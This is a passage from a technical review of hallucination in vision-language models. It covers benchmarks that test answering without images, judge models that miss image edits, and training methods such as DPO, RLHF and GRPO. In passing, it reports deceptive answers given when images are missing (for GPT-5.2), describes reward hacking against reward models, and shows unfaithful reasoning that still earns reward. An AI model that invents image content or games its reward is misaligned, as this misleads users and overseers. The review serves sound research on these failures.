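| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to say that the image is missing, so GPT-5.2 followed the format instead of abstaining. But its rate was also 20 points higher than GPT-5.1's with lenient formats, so strict prompts can't be the only cause. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's estimate of the overall deception rate in ordinary ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. A general improvement in honesty can therefore hide much worse behavior when images are missing.

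These figures are a year old, and rates from different tests are hard to compare. GPT-5 had a rate of 9% in OpenAI's test, but it was in the group of models that averaged more than 60% on Phantom-0.

### Questions that a model can answer from the text

A model may also answer a question correctly when the image is missing. This is evidence of a problem with the benchmark more than with the model, because the text of the question gives away the answer or makes it easy to guess. Inventing image content and answering correctly from the text alone can occur separately. A model that says "I see no image, but the answer is probably B" has invented nothing, but if B is correct, the question is a poor test of vision.

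Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images, using the same prompts, and calculated:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

The models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99% and were highest for medical benchmarks.

The mirage score counts lucky guesses. On VQA-RAD, a medical benchmark of yes-or-no questions, a model that gets 75% right with the images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 67%, even though the text didn't help it. A fairer comparison subtracts the accuracy expected by chance from both accuracies. The last column below does this for three of the benchmarks, using the counts that Asadi and colleagues report. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM questions have five options, and MMMU-Pro questions have four.

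| Model and benchmark | Without images | With images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

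The adjusted scores are still well above zero, even on MMMU-Pro, whose developers had filtered out questions that text-only models could solve. But the counts don't support the claim by Asadi and colleagues that every model got more of its accuracy from the text than from the images on every benchmark. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and 36.7 points more with them. The counts may come from a separate set of runs, and some of Gemini's lower scores may be due to abstention.

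The clearest evidence that a model can score well on an image benchmark without the images comes from Asadi and colleagues. They trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from the ReXVQA benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat every multimodal model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Patterns in the questions must therefore be enough for a high score. The result doesn't show that the multimodal models used those patterns, since they hadn't had the same training.

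Benchmark developers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess, but this may find too few of them. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to guess, it did worse on all three benchmarks in the table than when they left the image out without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the instruction in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model responding as if there were an image uses patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. The instruction may also have changed the model's reasoning in other ways, and they acknowledge that they did not identify the mechanism.

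The proposed remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This left only 23 to 26% of the questions in the three benchmarks. Many of the removed questions may have been sound, because when three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

The cleaning also makes the remaining questions unusually hard. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing, probably because the procedure keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong option. Asadi and colleagues say these scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. Even for that purpose, the evidence is limited. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed places on two of them, but by only one or two points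 on about 500 questions.

A question can also include an image that isn't needed to answer it. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark covering many academic subjects, reports large drops in accuracy when the images are removed. Models could still answer some questions, however, because the text contained most of the decisive information or because they could rule out the other options. Such questions may test physics or medicine well, but correct answers to them are poor evidence that a model has used the image.

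### Why training lets a model ignore the image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain mathematically why ordinary training does little to prevent these failures. Training penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the correct answer. The lowest average penalty that a model can reach without the image exceeds the lowest it can reach with the image by

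I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here Q is the question, V the image and A the answer. H measures how uncertain the answer is, given the terms after the bar. The difference is the information the image adds about the answer beyond what the question provides.

Suppose 95% of the hobs in the training photographs have four burners and the rest have six. A model that ignores the image can assign 95% probability to "four" and 5% to "six", for an average penalty of 0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05), or about 0.29 bits. Always counting correctly would remove only this small penalty. If kettles come in eight equally common colours, a model that ignores the image has an average penalty of 3 bits, so the incentive to use the image is about ten times as strong. This calculation treats each kind of question separately, but a model that has learned to use the image for kettles may well use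 it for hobs too.

Ordinary training also includes no questions with a missing or unrelated image, so the model doesn't learn how to handle them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it had received the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. This would explain the excess of diseases in Gemini's diagnoses, since published medical images tend to show something noteworthy.

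### Blank images and wrong images

Ahmed and colleagues tested ten open models on 1,000 questions, asking each question with the correct image, a black image, another image of the same kind and an image of a different kind. For a question about a chest X-ray, the last two might be another patient's X-ray and a scanned document. The judge received a caption of the image given to the model, so a response that correctly described the wrong image did not count as a mirage.

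The mirage rate ranged from 45% to 88% on the three kinds of invalid input combined. Training the models to decline such inputs lowered the rate to between 3% and 18%, but the models then also declined some valid questions.

Responses are harder to grade when the original image is replaced with a wrong one of the same kind than when it is replaced with a black one. Two people who checked samples of the responses disagreed on 46 of 140 cases with wrong images of the same kind and 13 of 140 with black images. Another patient's X-ray may happen to show what the question asks about, in which case answering isn't clearly a mistake.

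Still, replacing the image with an unrelated one is a useful check, because a model may react to the absence of an image without using the content of one. Khanbayov and Kurban found signs of this in their audit of judge models. Four proprietary judges changed their verdicts an average of 77% of the time when given a blank image instead of the original, and 57% when given an unrelated one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 90% and 33%. Four open judges showed the opposite pattern, changing their verdicts 24% of the time for blank images and 41% for unrelated ones. A large change when the image is removed is therefore weak evidence that a model's answer depends on what the image shows.

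### HallusionBench and its paired images

Editing one detail avoids that problem because the model always receives an image of the expected kind. HallusionBench, published in 2024, includes pairs of original and edited images, with yes-or-no questions whose correct answers can differ between the two. For example, the original chart might show higher sales for one company than another, and the edited copy might reverse the order. HalluSegBench, described earlier, applies the same idea to masks.

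The main HallusionBench scores require several correct answers. Question-pair accuracy gives credit only if a model answers a question correctly for both versions of the image, and figure accuracy only if it answers every question about a figure correctly. When the correct answers for the two versions are opposites, a model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice and scores 0% on those pairs. Random guessing scores about 25% on pairs, as it does on VideoHallucer.

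*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* reports that LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, had a question-pair accuracy of 10.8% and a figure accuracy of 17.9%. The model's share of yes answers was 29 percentage points too high, a familiar bias, and wrong yes answers made up 76% of its errors. VCD, which contrasts the image with a noisy copy, raised question-pair accuracy to 14.7% but lowered figure accuracy to 15.3%. These scores are too old to be much evidence about current models.

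A model can use the image and still answer a HallusionBench question wrongly, because some of the images are optical illusions. For example, it may say that two equal lines differ in length because they look unequal. The benchmark therefore sorts errors into "language hallucination", "visual illusion" and a mixed group, which made up 35%, 42% and 23% of LLaVA-1.5's errors, respectively. Sorting errors by cause is difficult, though, because a model that gives the same answer before and after an edit may simply have missed the edit.

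### When a model misses the edit

Khanbayov and Kurban studied this problem in judge models, which often grade other models' reasoning. They started with an image and a correct piece of reasoning about it, then made a copy of the reasoning with one false visual claim. In the kitchen example, the kettle is red in the correct version and blue in the corrupted one. They also edited the image to make the false claim true, here by turning the kettle blue.

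A judge that uses the image should reject the corrupted reasoning when it sees the red kettle and accept it when it sees the blue one. As a control, the judge also grades the reasoning with a re-encoded copy of the original, in which the file has changed but the content has not. The Verdict Grounding Score compares the two kinds of change:

VGS = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after the harmless re-encoding

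Khanbayov and Kurban also measured how often the judge, when given the original image, scores the correct reasoning above the corrupted reasoning. They call this the grounded-error detection rate (GEDR).

VGS alone can't distinguish a judge that never looks at the image from one that reads every original image correctly but can't see any of the edits, perhaps because they are too subtle. Both have a VGS of 0 because their verdicts don't change after an edit. The second judge has a GEDR of 1, while the first has a GEDR of at most 0.5 if the wording of the two pieces of reasoning contains no clues.

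The two scores together can give an estimate of how many edits a judge misses. Suppose that its verdict depends only on whether the colour it reads from the image matches the colour in the reasoning. With the original image, it will prefer the correct reasoning whenever it reads the colour correctly, so GEDR equals its reading accuracy on originals. With the edited image, its verdict on the corrupted reasoning will change whenever it reads the new colour correctly. VGS is therefore its reading accuracy on edited images minus its response to the harmless change. Subtracting gives

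GEDR − VGS = accuracy on originals − accuracy on edits + response to the harmless change

If "missed edits" means the fall in reading accuracy from originals to edits, then

missed edits = (GEDR − VGS) − response to the harmless change

GPT-4o had an average GEDR of 0.65, a VGS of 0.43 and a response of about 0.09 to the harmless change. Its missed-edit rate is (0.65 − 0.43) − 0.09, or 0.13. This means it read about 65% of the originals and 52% of the edited images correctly.

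Khanbayov and Kurban describe this figure as the rate at which a judge reads the original correctly and the edit incorrectly, but the formula also subtracts the rate at which the reverse happens. If GPT-4o read only the original correctly in 20 of 100 pairs, and only the edit correctly in seven, the result would still be 0.13.

### Results for nine judges

The table gives each judge's average over four sets of images. Eight of the nine judges are from 2025 or earlier. Khanbayov and Kurban added Gemini 3.5 Flash in August 2026.

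| Judge | VGS | GEDR | Response to harmless change | Missed edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
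| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.46 |

VGS was no higher than GEDR in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and image set. The exception, Qwen2.5-VL on MathVista, involved only 16 images. On the two larger sets, the typical judge detected only about half of the edits to details it could otherwise read. Khanbayov and Kurban had noticed the pattern before they derived the formula that explains it, so they wrote down a prediction for a new judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, before testing it. That judge's VGS was below its GEDR on all four sets.

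They warn that anyone who relies on VGS alone may discard a useful judge. They count six combinations with a VGS below 0.20 and a GEDR above 0.5 as certain false alarms, meaning that the judge must have used the image despite its low VGS. That claim is too strong, because four of the six results could be due to chance. Their GEDRs were 0.51 on 100 images, 0.56 on 16, and 0.56 and 0.58 on 104 each. Only the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HallusionBench, at 0.71, and Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA, at 1.00, are convincing.

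### The Llama-3.2-Vision case

The ScienceQA images are maps of the United States with one state highlighted, and the question asks for that state's capital. Llama-3.2-Vision scored the correct reasoning above the corrupted reasoning for all 22 maps, so its GEDR was 1.00. When the researchers moved the highlight to make the corrupted reasoning true, the model still scored the original reasoning higher for every map, and its VGS was 0.00.

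In an earlier version of the map set, judges that saw no map still caught nearly every error, because the false capital usually wasn't among the answer choices. Fixing this cut the set from 48 questions to 22, and judges without the map then caught between 36% and 64% of the errors. Even a judge that caught 64% on average would be very unlikely to catch all 22 from the text alone, so Llama, which did catch all 22, almost certainly used the maps.

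The formula counts every edit as missed by Llama, but a follow-up experiment suggests that this is because Llama's individual scores rarely crossed the threshold between acceptance and rejection. Its average score did respond to the edits, moving from 8.2 to 6.5. GEDR detects any clear difference between two scores, whereas VGS detects only a change of verdict. Suppose a judge accepts anything above 5 and gives the corrupted reasoning 6 with the original map and 9 with the edited one. Its score has changed, but the formula counts the edit as missed because the verdict is the same. The same effect could inflate the missed-edit rates of other judges.

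The follow-up also asked open judges directly what they saw in each image. Llama's reading accuracy on the original maps differed from its GEDR by 0.86, though the derivation requires them to be equal. This case is a good reason not to rely on VGS alone, but it isn't evidence that the edits were hard to see.

### Assumptions and small samples

The formula also assumes that a judge never misreads the original image as showing the exact false value in the corrupted reasoning. This assumption is reasonable for a number on a chart, but it fails when a detail has only two possible values, as in HallusionBench and MathVista, because every misreading then produces the false value.

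Suppose a judge reads such details correctly 80% of the time, both before and after the edit, and its errors are independent. Its verdict changes when it reads both images correctly (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both incorrectly (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which together happen 68% of the time. If it never responds to the harmless change, its VGS is 0.68 and its GEDR is 0.80. The formula then gives a missed-edit rate of 0.12, even though the judge reads the edited images as well as the originals.

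GPT-4o's average of 0.13 includes both of these sets. Its rates were 0.23 on ChartQA (100 images), 0.21 on HallusionBench (104 images), 0.07 on MathVista (16 images) and 0.00 on ScienceQA (22 images). The average gives the four sets equal weight. Weighted by the number of images, the rate would be about 0.19. The 0.13 follows the formula correctly, but it is a rough estimate of how often GPT-4o misses edits.

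The edits were mostly valid. People checked 50 from ChartQA and 50 from HallusionBench and found all 100 valid. Khanbayov and Kurban dropped a fifth set, of everyday photographs, because only 70% of its edits were valid after seven rounds of improvements.

It remains unclear why the judges missed edits. If the edits were too subtle, larger ones should have changed more verdicts. Khanbayov and Kurban tested this by changing the bars in charts by different amounts. Three of the four open judges did not respond more to larger changes, and the fourth showed a slight trend that made almost no practical difference. A judge may also detect an edit but still give a verdict based on prior expectations. The formula doesn't distinguish this from failing to detect the edit.

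Neither score predicted how well a judge would choose among several answers. VisualPRM had the second-highest VGS but chose a visually wrong answer for 42% of the charts, far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose VGS was much lower.

The same ambiguity affects tests of ordinary answers. If a model still says "four" after a photograph of a hob is edited to show six burners, researchers should also check whether it can count burners in unedited photographs of unusual hobs. If it can, its failure on the edited photograph is not enough to conclude that it ignores images.

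### Signals inside the model

Some researchers try to measure dependence on the image from a model's internal workings, but these signals are still weak evidence. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* uses the difference between a word's log-probability with the image and its log-probability with the visual features set to zero. On 50 COCO photographs, this difference predicted hallucinated objects with an AUROC of 0.588. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated word is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance. The model's uncertainty about each word had an AUROC of 0.380, so treating the more certain words as suspicious would have scored 0.620, higher than the probe. *Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that simple linear classifiers could recognise mirage-related answers from the activations of two open models, and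 did so better than a classifier that used only the words. Attention to image tokens can mislead. When Cao and colleagues examined hallucinated answers, the layer with the most attention to the image favoured the correct answer in only 7.7% of cases. An attention weight doesn't show what information a token takes from the image or whether later layers use it. To establish that an answer depends on the image, researchers have to change the image and see whether the answer changes.

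## Training that rewards fewer hallucinations

Developers also use hallucination checks in training, rewarding a model for answers with fewer unsupported statements. The model's hallucination score usually falls. This may be because it uses the image better or because it makes some other kind of error instead.

A convincing reduction in hallucination has to meet three criteria. First, the model makes fewer unsupported claims while still describing as much of the image. Second, it gets better at telling present objects from absent ones, which raises d′, rather than just answering "no" more often. Third, it improves on types of error that its training didn't target. This last criterion is hard to meet; when Yang and colleagues trained a model to withhold bounding boxes for absent objects, for example, its POPE score hardly changed.

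Each kind of shift needs its own measurement:

| Shift towards | Example from the kitchen photograph | Measurement that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The description no longer mentions the knife block | Coverage or recall, with average length |
| Saying no | The model denies that there is a bowl | Hit rate and false-alarm rate, and d′ |
| Abstention | The model declines to give the kettle's colour | Share of answerable questions it declines |
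| Untested errors | It stops inventing toasters but miscounts burners | A separate rate for each type of error |
| Reasoning text | It reasons about a toaster, then leaves it out of the answer | Grades for the claims in the reasoning |

### How preference training works

In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one marked better than the other. People or a judge model can rank two answers that the model generated. People can also correct the mistakes in one answer, and the corrected version is then marked as the better one.

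The older way to use such pairs starts with a reward model, which learns to give the better answer a higher score. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training aims to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the original model

The distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kinds that the reward model can score accurately. Even so, the model may learn to give answers that score well only because the reward model overrates them, which researchers call reward hacking.

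Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, uses this loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(w) ÷ π₀(w)] − β log[π(l) ÷ π₀(l)])

Here w is the better answer and l the worse one. π(w) is the probability the model now gives w, and π₀(w) is the probability a frozen copy from before training gives it. The first ratio is above 1 if training has made w more likely, and the second is above 1 if training has made l more likely. The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is large when that number is small. With a larger β, smaller changes in probability are enough to lower the loss, so the model stays closer to the frozen copy.

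Suppose w describes a bowl of lemons beside the kettle, and l describes a toaster there instead. Before training, both ratios are 1, so σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of w and cuts that of l to a quarter, the difference between the logarithms is log 8. With β at 0.1, the loss is 0.59. The loss would be the same if the probability of w had halved and that of l had fallen to a sixteenth, because it depends only on how much one changes relative to the other. The loss also does not show why the probabilities changed. The model may have learned to use what the image shows on the counter, or only to avoid mentioning toasters.

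Each DPO training step gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model have the same ideal solution, provided that the chance of someone preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. In practice, reinforcement learning scores new answers as the model changes, while ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, which may no longer resemble what the model writes.

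### LLaVA-RLHF: ranked answers and a learned reward

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply reinforcement learning from human feedback to a multimodal model, in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. For about $3,000, crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of answers. From each pair, they chose the answer with fewer hallucinations or, if neither had any, the more helpful one.

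Training with an ordinary reward model made answers longer rather than more accurate. Sun and colleagues therefore added a penalty for length and gave the reward model extra facts, such as five human-written captions of each COCO photograph. The table compares their models just before and after reinforcement learning.

| LLaVA model | MMHal-Bench grade (0 to 6) | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | POPE F1 | POPE yes-rate |
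|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 1.76 | 67% | 82.7% | 47.1% |
| 7B, after | 2.05 | 68% | 81.5% | 41.8% |
| 13B, before | 2.43 | 55% | 82.8% | 41.9% |
| 13B, after | 2.53 | 57% | 81.9% | 39.0% |

MMHal-Bench grades rose but hallucination rates did not fall, perhaps because informative answers also earn higher grades. Sun and colleagues report a 60% improvement over other models, on questions they chose because an earlier LLaVA model had hallucinated on them.

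After reinforcement learning, the 7B model's hit rate on the adversarial version of POPE fell from 80% to 75% and its false-alarm rate from 19% to 13%, calculated from the published accuracy and yes-rate. Its d′ rose only from 1.70 to 1.78, so most of the change was a greater tendency to answer no. One published example suggests that the model also became more likely to abstain. When asked about the gender of a motorcycle's rider, it answered before the training that the rider was a man. Afterwards it answered that the image didn't give enough information, although nobody was riding the motorcycle.

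The main results don't include coverage or average length. Sun and colleagues themselves warn that short or evasive answers can do well on MMHal-Bench.

### RLHF-V: corrected segments

When people rank two long answers, each may contain different mistakes, and the ranking doesn't identify which words were wrong. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators correct about 1,400 answers from Muffin, an open 13B model, instead of ranking them. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. The researchers then used a form of DPO that gives words in corrected segments five times the weight of the others.

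They also made two changes unrelated to preferences. They fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a set of questions with human answers, and they stopped cropping the training images, because a crop can remove an object that the text mentions. For the table, people graded 146 answers, and each figure is the share of those answers with at least one error of that type.

| Muffin version | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any type |
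|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.6% | 16.4% | 26.0% | 74.7% |
| VQAv2 fine-tuning only | 34.3% | 17.1% | 17.1% | 65.1% |
| Full RLHF-V | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% |

Fine-tuning on ordinary questions produced half of the overall improvement and most of the improvement on numbers. The corrections seem to account for the gains on objects and positions. The 34.8% reduction in the paper's summary is the relative reduction for objects alone, and the relative reduction for all types together is 25.7%.

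The corrections covered all of these types, so the gains are not evidence that the training reduces other types of error. The evidence on whether the trained model leaves out more content is mixed. GPT-4's rating of how informative the answers were rose from 33.4 to 40.0 on MMHal-Bench, but its rating of detailed descriptions on another benchmark fell from 79.7 to 75.3. The main results do not include object recall or answer length, which would show whether the descriptions had lost content.

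Yu and colleagues also tested whether RLHF-V relied less on what is typical of a scene. They compared how often models invented common objects overall with how often they did so in scenes where those objects are expected, such as bottles in kitchens. Averaged over four kinds of scene, the rate rose from 3.9% overall to 5.6% in the expected scenes for RLHF-V, and from 21.8% to 31.0% for LLaVA-1.5. They stress that RLHF-V's increase is much smaller in percentage points. But both rates rose by a little over 40% in relative terms, so RLHF-V may mention fewer false objects everywhere and still be as skewed towards typical ones.

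### RLAIF-V: feedback from another model

Human corrections are expensive, so *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with feedback from open models. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote several answers to the same question, and a language model split each answer into claims. LLaVA-NeXT-34B, a larger multimodal model, then checked each claim by answering a yes-or-no question about the image. In each pair of answers, the one with fewer rejected claims became the preferred answer. Training had four rounds, each using new answers from the latest version of the model so that the pairs did not become outdated.

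People agreed with 96.7% of the rankings made by splitting the answers, compared with 66.7% when the same model gave each answer a single overall grade. In a smaller training experiment, 54.5% of the untrained model's descriptions included a false object. Training with overall grades reduced this only to 53.1%, while training with split answers reduced it to 20.6%.

In the main experiment, that share fell to 10.5% on Object HalBench, a CHAIR-style test with COCO photographs, a relative drop of 80.7%. When people graded the answers for all types of error, the share with a hallucination fell from 67.1% to 44.5%, a relative drop of 33.7%. The test limited to listed objects made the improvement look more than twice as large.

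To avoid a shift towards shorter answers, Yu and colleagues dropped pairs until the better and worse answers differed by less than one word in average length. But they ranked answers by the number of rejected claims rather than the proportion, and the step that splits answers into claims leaves out opinions. An answer that uses half its words to describe the room's pleasant atmosphere has fewer claims to reject than an equally long one that lists what is on the counter, so matching length doesn't remove the incentive to say less about the image.

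A related problem appeared when the researchers used the trained model's own probabilities to choose the best of 64 answers. The chosen answers were 7.7 words shorter than average. When they corrected for length, the chosen answers were 3.9 words longer than average.

They also used AMBER, which can measure how many of an image's objects a caption covers, but they ran only its yes-or-no questions. Accuracy on those questions rose from 73.5% to 76.8%. The main results show fewer hallucinations, but they don't show that the first two criteria were met, because they include neither the yes-rate for the questions nor the coverage for the captions.

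### VIGIL: the same answer with and without the image

None of these methods checks whether the model used the image. If the question alone makes the better answer likely, a model can lower its DPO loss by relying more on its language prior. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Staying VIGILant*, add a second loss to prevent this. Their method, VIGIL, computes the probability of the better answer twice, once normally and once with the text tokens blocked from attending to the image tokens. The quantity it tries to raise is

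gain = log(probability with the image) − log(probability without it)

The added loss has the same form as DPO but uses the same answer twice. The answer with the image visible replaces w, and the answer with the image hidden replaces l. The loss has a lower weight for answers that already depend strongly on the image.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The GRPO variant uses reinforcement learning with accuracy on POPE as its reward. MathVista tests mathematical reasoning about images.

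| Training | POPE F1, adversarial | MMHal-Bench | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 80.5 | 34.5 | 48.2 |
| With DPO | 82.8 | 36.8 | 48.0 |
| GRPO variant | 84.1 | 37.5 | 50.1 |
| With VIGIL | 86.9 | 40.2 | 49.5 |

VIGIL did better on POPE than a model trained directly for POPE accuracy. But the two differ in both algorithm and reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the image. Removing only the image hiding from VIGIL tests this more directly, and it lowered F1 on the random version of POPE from 88.5 to 85.3.

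F1 can still rise just because a model becomes readier to say yes. For example, a model with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 3% has an F1 of 84%. If those rates rise to 90% and 10%, F1 rises to 90% while d′ stays at about 2.56. Xiao and colleagues don't report the yes-rate, caption coverage or caption length.

The reported average gain on questions that depend heavily on the image rose from 2.1 with DPO to 7.2 with VIGIL. VIGIL trains the model to increase this gain, so the rise shows mainly that training worked as intended. The gain can also rise without better vision. If the probability of "red" stays at 0.6 with the image and falls from 0.4 to 0.1 without it, the gain rises from 0.41 to 1.79, though the model is no better at seeing the kettle's color. A model that is less confident without an image might well describe nonexistent images less often, but that is a different improvement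 from seeing real images more accurately.

Performance on a task outside the training objective would be better evidence. After supervised fine-tuning, 45.2% of the model's boxes on RefCOCOg were correct, and VIGIL raised this to 49.5%. The starting score is surprisingly low for this family of models, since Dong and colleagues measured about 90% for the 72B version. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model writing more boxes in the right format.

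The published figures also contain inconsistencies. DPO's F1 on the random version of POPE is 86.2 in one table and 82.8 in another. The adversarial scores for a second model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, match those for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to the decimal under all four training methods compared, so the second model's scores should not count as independent confirmation until someone has checked them.

Xiao and colleagues looked for errors in a model's reasoning text by having GPT-4o compare the first visual claim with the image. GPT-4o's judgments matched human judgments in 92.3% of 300 cases. This check would miss a false claim later in the reasoning.

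### "Ground What You See": rewarding a useful caption

In *Ground What You See*, Pan, Gan and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning can increase hallucination. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with ordinary GRPO and with a modified version of it.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | POPE | VideoHallucer | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4 | 46.5 | 63.7 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 83.6 | 42.3 | 69.3 |
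| Modified GRPO | 88.7 | 50.8 | 69.4 |

In the modified version, the model plans where to look and writes a caption before it reasons and answers. A separate language model then tries to answer the question from the caption, without the image, and the caption earns a reward if that answer is correct. Pan and colleagues also train only on the half of the questions whose rewards vary most, which the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. Another loss term limits how much learning from one example changes the answers to unrelated ones.

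Each part contributed to the result. The VideoHallucer score was 48.6 without the caption reward, 47.6 without the caption stage, and 48.3 without the term that limits interference. Training on all of the questions gave 49.4.

The VideoHallucer result is fairly good evidence of better discrimination, because the questions are paired and answering "no" more often would not reliably raise the score. But Pan and colleagues don't report coverage or separate rates for types of error the training didn't target.

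Under the caption reward, hallucinations could also shift into the reasoning text. If the question is about the kettle's colour, a caption that mentions a red kettle and a toaster that isn't in the image earns the full reward. The language model may even guess the answer without help from the caption. Researchers would have to grade the captions directly to learn whether such errors became more common.

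Testing on AMBER would help describe results like these more fully. Zhang and colleagues used it to test MESA, a method that involves no retraining, on LLaVA-1.5. The share of captions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 27.4%, while coverage barely changed, from 50.9% to 50.4%. On the yes-or-no questions, precision rose from 81.9% to 90.3% and recall from 73.1% to 85.4%. MESA thus meets the first two criteria on this benchmark, and a retrained model could be tested with the same measurements.

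### When training and testing overlap

Using the same judge to train and evaluate a model can make the training look more successful than it is. Suppose 10 of a model's 100 claims are false, and the judge detects only five of them, mostly invented objects. If training removes exactly those five errors, the judge will detect no hallucinations, although five false claims remain.

Using the same images in training and testing may have a similar effect. Some of RLAIF-V's training questions were about COCO photographs, which Object HalBench also uses. For MMHal-Bench, Sun and colleagues wrote new questions about photographs from another collection, Open Images. The table shows the share of answers with a hallucination before and after training.

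| Model | Object HalBench (COCO) | MMHal-Bench (Open Images) |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | 50.5% → 12.2% | 68.8% → 52.1% |
| RLAIF-V 7B | 54.5% → 10.5% | 63.5% → 32.3% |
| RLAIF-V 12B | 19.4% → 4.5% | 36.5% → 32.3% |

All three improved much more on Object HalBench, which uses COCO photographs, than on MMHal-Bench. The photographs may not be the only reason, since Object HalBench counts only the objects on its list in long descriptions, while MMHal-Bench covers many types of error.

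Human grading gives some reassurance about the judge. LLaVA-NeXT supplied the feedback for training the 7B model, but people graded the final test. They found hallucinations in 44.5% of the 7B model's answers and 53.4% of LLaVA-NeXT's, so the trained model did more than copy its judge's weaknesses.

The 12B model, OmniLMM, judged its own claims during training, so independent tests matter even more for it. After training, people found hallucinations in 25 fewer of its 146 responses, which were answers to the 96 MMHal-Bench questions and 50 descriptions of COCO photographs. On the 96 questions alone, GPT-4 found only four fewer answers with hallucinations. Either people noticed improvements that GPT-4 missed, or most of the improvement was in the photograph descriptions.

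## Training that rewards correct final answers

Developers can also reward a model only for reaching the right final answer. They give it questions with known answers, such as geometry problems with diagrams, let it reason in writing, and check its final answer. They use this training mainly to improve mathematical reasoning about images. The reward takes little computation, but it does not depend on whether the reasoning describes the image correctly.

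### How GRPO scores a group of answers

The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which several of the earlier training experiments also used. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each a reward, and GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training then makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less likely. For each token, it tries to raise

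min(r × advantage, clip(r) × advantage) − β × distance from the original model

Here r is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and clip(r) keeps that ratio within a narrow range, for example 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token in a good answer has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further in that step brings no benefit. The last term is the same kind of penalty as in preference training.

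Suppose a model gets the earlier question about the cake, which went in at 3:30 and needs 50 minutes, with the kitchen clock showing 4:10. It writes five answers:

| Reasoning | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wall clock shows 4:10 and the cake is due at 4:20 | 10 minutes | 1 | +1.22 |
| The oven's display shows 4:10 and the cake is due at 4:20 (no display is visible) | 10 minutes | 1 | +1.22 |
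| The wall clock shows 4:10 and the cake is due at 4:30 | 20 minutes | 0 | −0.82 |
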